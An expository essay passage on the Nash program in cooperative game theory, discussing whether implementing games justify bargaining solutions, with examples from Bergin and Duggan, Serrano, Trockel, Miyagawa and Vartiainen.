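*An Implementation-theoretic Approach to Non-cooperative Foundations* (Bergin and Duggan, 1999) shows that a game does little to justify a solution if its rules may depend on the players' utilities. In the paper's game for three or more players, each player names a list of payoffs that the solution recommends. If all of them, or all but one, name the same list, they receive those payoffs. Otherwise they receive a list from the solution that the designer fixed in advance. The equilibrium payoffs are exactly those of the solution, whatever the solution is. For three partners, the Nash solution recommends only one list, with utilities of about 0.447, 0.4 and 0.4, so each partner can name only that list. Bergin and Duggan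 use the game to show that the Nash program's problem is trivial in purely technical terms, and that the difficulty lies in finding rules that stay fixed while preferences change. They do not propose the game as a model of bargaining.

### What utility pairs leave out

A theorist cannot always translate a game from utilities into money, because different situations can have the same set of utility pairs. The partners' frontier is u2 = 1 − u1². It would be the same if player 1 were risk-neutral and player 2 were risk-averse, with a utility of 1 − (1 − z)² for a share z. A game defined only on utilities therefore gives the same result in both cases, and the Nash utilities are 0.577 and 0.667. But player 1's share of the money is 1/3 in the original problem and 0.577 in the other, so an arbitrator dividing the money needs to know the partners' actual utility functions.

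Bergin and Duggan build a framework around this gap. Cooperative theory usually starts from a table of the payoffs that each group of players can secure. The framework connects this table to the underlying situation in two ways. Effectivity is the step from the players' actions and preferences to the table. It depends on timing, since a group that must commit before the others act may be able to guarantee less than one that can wait and respond. Supportability is the reverse step, in which a table is supportable if some real situation could have produced it. The conditions for this are weak. One is that two groups acting together must be able to secure whatever they could secure separately.

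They recommend that theorists describe the physical outcomes and the preferences explicitly, define the solution as a choice of outcomes, and then look for rules that don't mention preferences but still resemble real negotiation.

A two-player example shows what can go wrong otherwise. Player 1 chooses U or D, and player 2 chooses L or R. Their preferences are of type A or type B.

| Joint plan | Utilities under A | Utilities under B |
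|---|---|---|
| U and L | (0, 0) | (2, −2) |
| U and R | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| D and L | (−2, 2) | (−1, 1) |
| D and R | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |

The solution is the core, which contains every joint plan that no player can improve on, alone or with the other, however any player left out responds. It includes U and L under A, and U and R under B. Suppose some game form fully implements it. Let player 1 follow the plan from the equilibrium under A that leads to U and L, while player 2 follows the plan from the equilibrium under B that leads to U and R. Under A, player 2 cannot gain by departing from the equilibrium, so the result must be U and L or D and R. Under B, player 1 cannot gain by departing from the equilibrium, so the result must be U and R or D and L. No result satisfies both conditions, so no such game form exists.

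Bergin and Duggan then describe another situation, with three actions for each player, that has the same payoff tables. There, the core consists of the same three plans under A and under B, and a simple game implements it. Each player names one of the three plans, and they get a bad outcome if they name different ones. One therefore cannot tell from the tables alone whether an arbitrator can succeed.

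### Making the solution itself the outcome

Serrano and Walter Trockel both tried to fit the Nash program into implementation theory, and came to opposite conclusions about simultaneous games. Serrano's *A comment on the Nash program and the theory of implementation* (1996) shows that the core is the only major cooperative solution that is Maskin monotonic, so the others need a stronger equilibrium concept, such as subgame perfection. Trockel's *Integrating the Nash program into mechanism theory* (2002) shows that if a solution is the Nash equilibrium of a suitable game, one can use that game to derive an implementation of the solution in Nash equilibrium.

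The conclusions differ because the two economists mean different things by an outcome. Haake and Trockel explain that, strictly speaking, nobody can implement a cooperative solution, because it assigns payoffs to payoff tables, while implementation theory deals with rules that assign outcomes to preferences. The solution first has to be turned into such a rule, and there are several ways to do this. Haake and Trockel treat bargaining solutions themselves as the outcomes. Each player then ranks the solutions by the payoff each would give them in the bargaining problem they actually face.

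In Howard's small example, the players can agree on S, which is worth 1 to each, or on V, which is worth 2 to player 2 and either nothing or 3/4 to player 1. If V is worth nothing to player 1, the outcomes "the Nash solution" and "always S" both lead to S, so the rule accepts both. If V is worth 3/4 to player 1, the Nash solution leads to V, so the rule no longer accepts "always S", and player 2 now prefers the Nash solution. Player 2's ranking changes when the rule's choice does, so Maskin monotonicity holds.

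This makes the two theories compatible and shows that the failure of monotonicity depends partly on how the theorist describes the problem. It doesn't help the arbitrator, because somebody must know whether V is worthless to player 1 to carry out the outcome "the Nash solution", and the game was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. An accountant who had known both partners for years could carry it out, but could also choose the division without the game.

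### Serrano's defence

Serrano thinks implementation theory and the Nash program are closer than they look. Implementation theory does not need an outside planner, because the players can design the rules themselves. The Nash program requires enforcement, since Nash assumed "a sort of umpire" who would hold the players to their commitments. In the 2020 survey, Serrano concedes that most games in the program depend on data a planner would lack, but argues that many can be adapted to work without it.

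The survey also proposes a practical use, which Serrano calls bargaining design and models on the auctions governments use to allocate radio spectrum. Each country in the European Union could prepare a plan for multilateral funding, knowing that chance will decide whose plan goes forward, so it would have to consider what the others would accept. Serrano expects it would be much harder to get countries to play integer games. Vicente Salas-Fumás objects that the program gives too little weight to transaction costs, and suggests a system of management to solve bargaining problems instead.

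Serrano makes only a modest claim about justification. He is reluctant to call a game that leads to a cooperative solution its "foundation", because the word suggests a solidity that a particular sequence of moves often lacks. He thinks the word fits the axioms better. Some economists, including Abhinay Muthoo, do call such a game a foundation, and hold that a cooperative solution matters mainly if someone has found one.

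Two games for larger groups support this caution. In Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell's game, a randomly chosen player makes an offer and may have to drop out if it fails. In Geoffroy de Clippel's variant, proposers risk removal only in the last of many rounds. If players can transfer utility to each other one for one, both games lead to the Shapley value, which gives each player the average of what they add to the groups they might join. If only the whole group can achieve anything, as in bargaining, Hart and Mas-Colell's game approaches the Nash solution, while de Clippel's approaches the Raiffa solution, which is more like the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. So if someone uses one of these games to justify the Shapley value, the bargaining solution they have to accept depends on which game they chose.

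### If any W will do

Miyagawa's game makes it harder to tell whether a game supports the solution it produces, because the arbitrator can get the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky or relative utilitarian solution by changing W in one rule. In the lectures *Mechanism Design view to the Nash Program*, Vartiainen (2011) concludes that any reasonable solution can be implemented, so consistency with rational play cannot be the real test of a solution.

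Evidence supports one solution over another only if it would have been different had the other been better. Miyagawa's game would have worked just as well for rival solutions. It produces the solution that maximizes the product of utilities because the arbitrator wrote that product into the rules, so its success seems to be no reason to prefer the product.

A game that implements a solution shows that an arbitrator can bring it about without knowing the players' preferences. The egalitarian solution cannot be implemented this way because it depends on the scale of utility. Implementability is therefore a minimum requirement for an arbitrator's solution, but it does not determine which of the implementable solutions to choose.

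### The case for natural rules

Vartiainen's lectures suggest that the real test is whether an intuitively appealing mechanism, such as one that is simple or in use, leads to the solution. On this view, the breakdown game supports the Nash solution in a way that Miyagawa's game cannot. The breakdown game's rules mention only offers, refusals and a small risk of breakdown, and the product of utilities appears in the analysis without being written into the rules.

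Nash offered a more precise standard than naturalness. A model of negotiation has to restrict what the players can do, but it must still let each use "all the essential strength of his position". Miyagawa's rules fall short of this when they let player 2 reply only with guarantees that have the same product as player 1's. If a negotiator asked why, the arbitrator could answer only that the product is the right measure of a good settlement, whereas a rule that the players take turns making offers needs no such defence.

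Naturalness also matters if the aim is to explain what people do. If bargainers actually take turns and fear a breakdown, there is reason to expect divisions close to Nash's. Whether they reach such divisions has to be tested, and Serrano lists how these games perform in the laboratory and in the field among the open questions.

### Why natural rules may not be enough

The ultimatum game is the simplest and most familiar such game, and nobody regards its outcome as an argument for giving player 1 everything. If we dismiss it because its result is unfair, we are judging the game by its solution, so we cannot then use a game to justify a solution.

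Vartiainen ends the lectures with this difficulty. If a solution is only as good as the mechanism that produces it, then finding a good solution means finding a good mechanism, and Vartiainen asks whether the two problems differ.

One could reply that we reject the ultimatum game because its procedure gives all the power to whoever speaks first, but the conditions we would put on a fair procedure look much like Nash's axioms. Equal turns and equal risks of breakdown play the role of Nash's symmetry axiom, and a refusal that reduces both players' prospects by the same fraction plays the role of the axiom that makes the units of utility irrelevant.

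Sometimes the designer takes the rules directly from an axiom. When three or more players make offers in turn and each has a veto, almost any division can be an equilibrium outcome if players lose little by refusing, because they can punish anyone who departs from it. Vijay Krishna and Serrano removed the extra equilibria by letting a player who accepts an offer leave with the agreed share while the rest go on bargaining. Serrano reports that the consistency axiom inspired this rule. It requires that the others' shares stay the same when some players leave with theirs, and Terje Lensberg had already used it to characterize the Nash solution. The game shows how to make the solution work for larger groups, but the support it gives the solution is not wholly independent, because its exit rule came from an axiom already used to characterize that solution.

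People may still find it easier to agree on rules than on results. Two partners who disagree about whether a third is a fair share might both accept that taking turns is fair, and then feel bound by the division it produces. No axiom about outcomes provides this kind of justification, but it works only if the partners judge the rules without looking ahead to the result, and these partners know each other's preferences well enough to calculate it. Player 1 gets a larger share from Moulin's auction than from the relative utilitarian version of Miyagawa's game, so player 1 will argue for the auction and player 2 for Miyagawa's game. Choosing the rules becomes another bargaining problem. Only the arbitrator, who cannot calculate the shares, has to judge the rules on grounds other than who gains from them.
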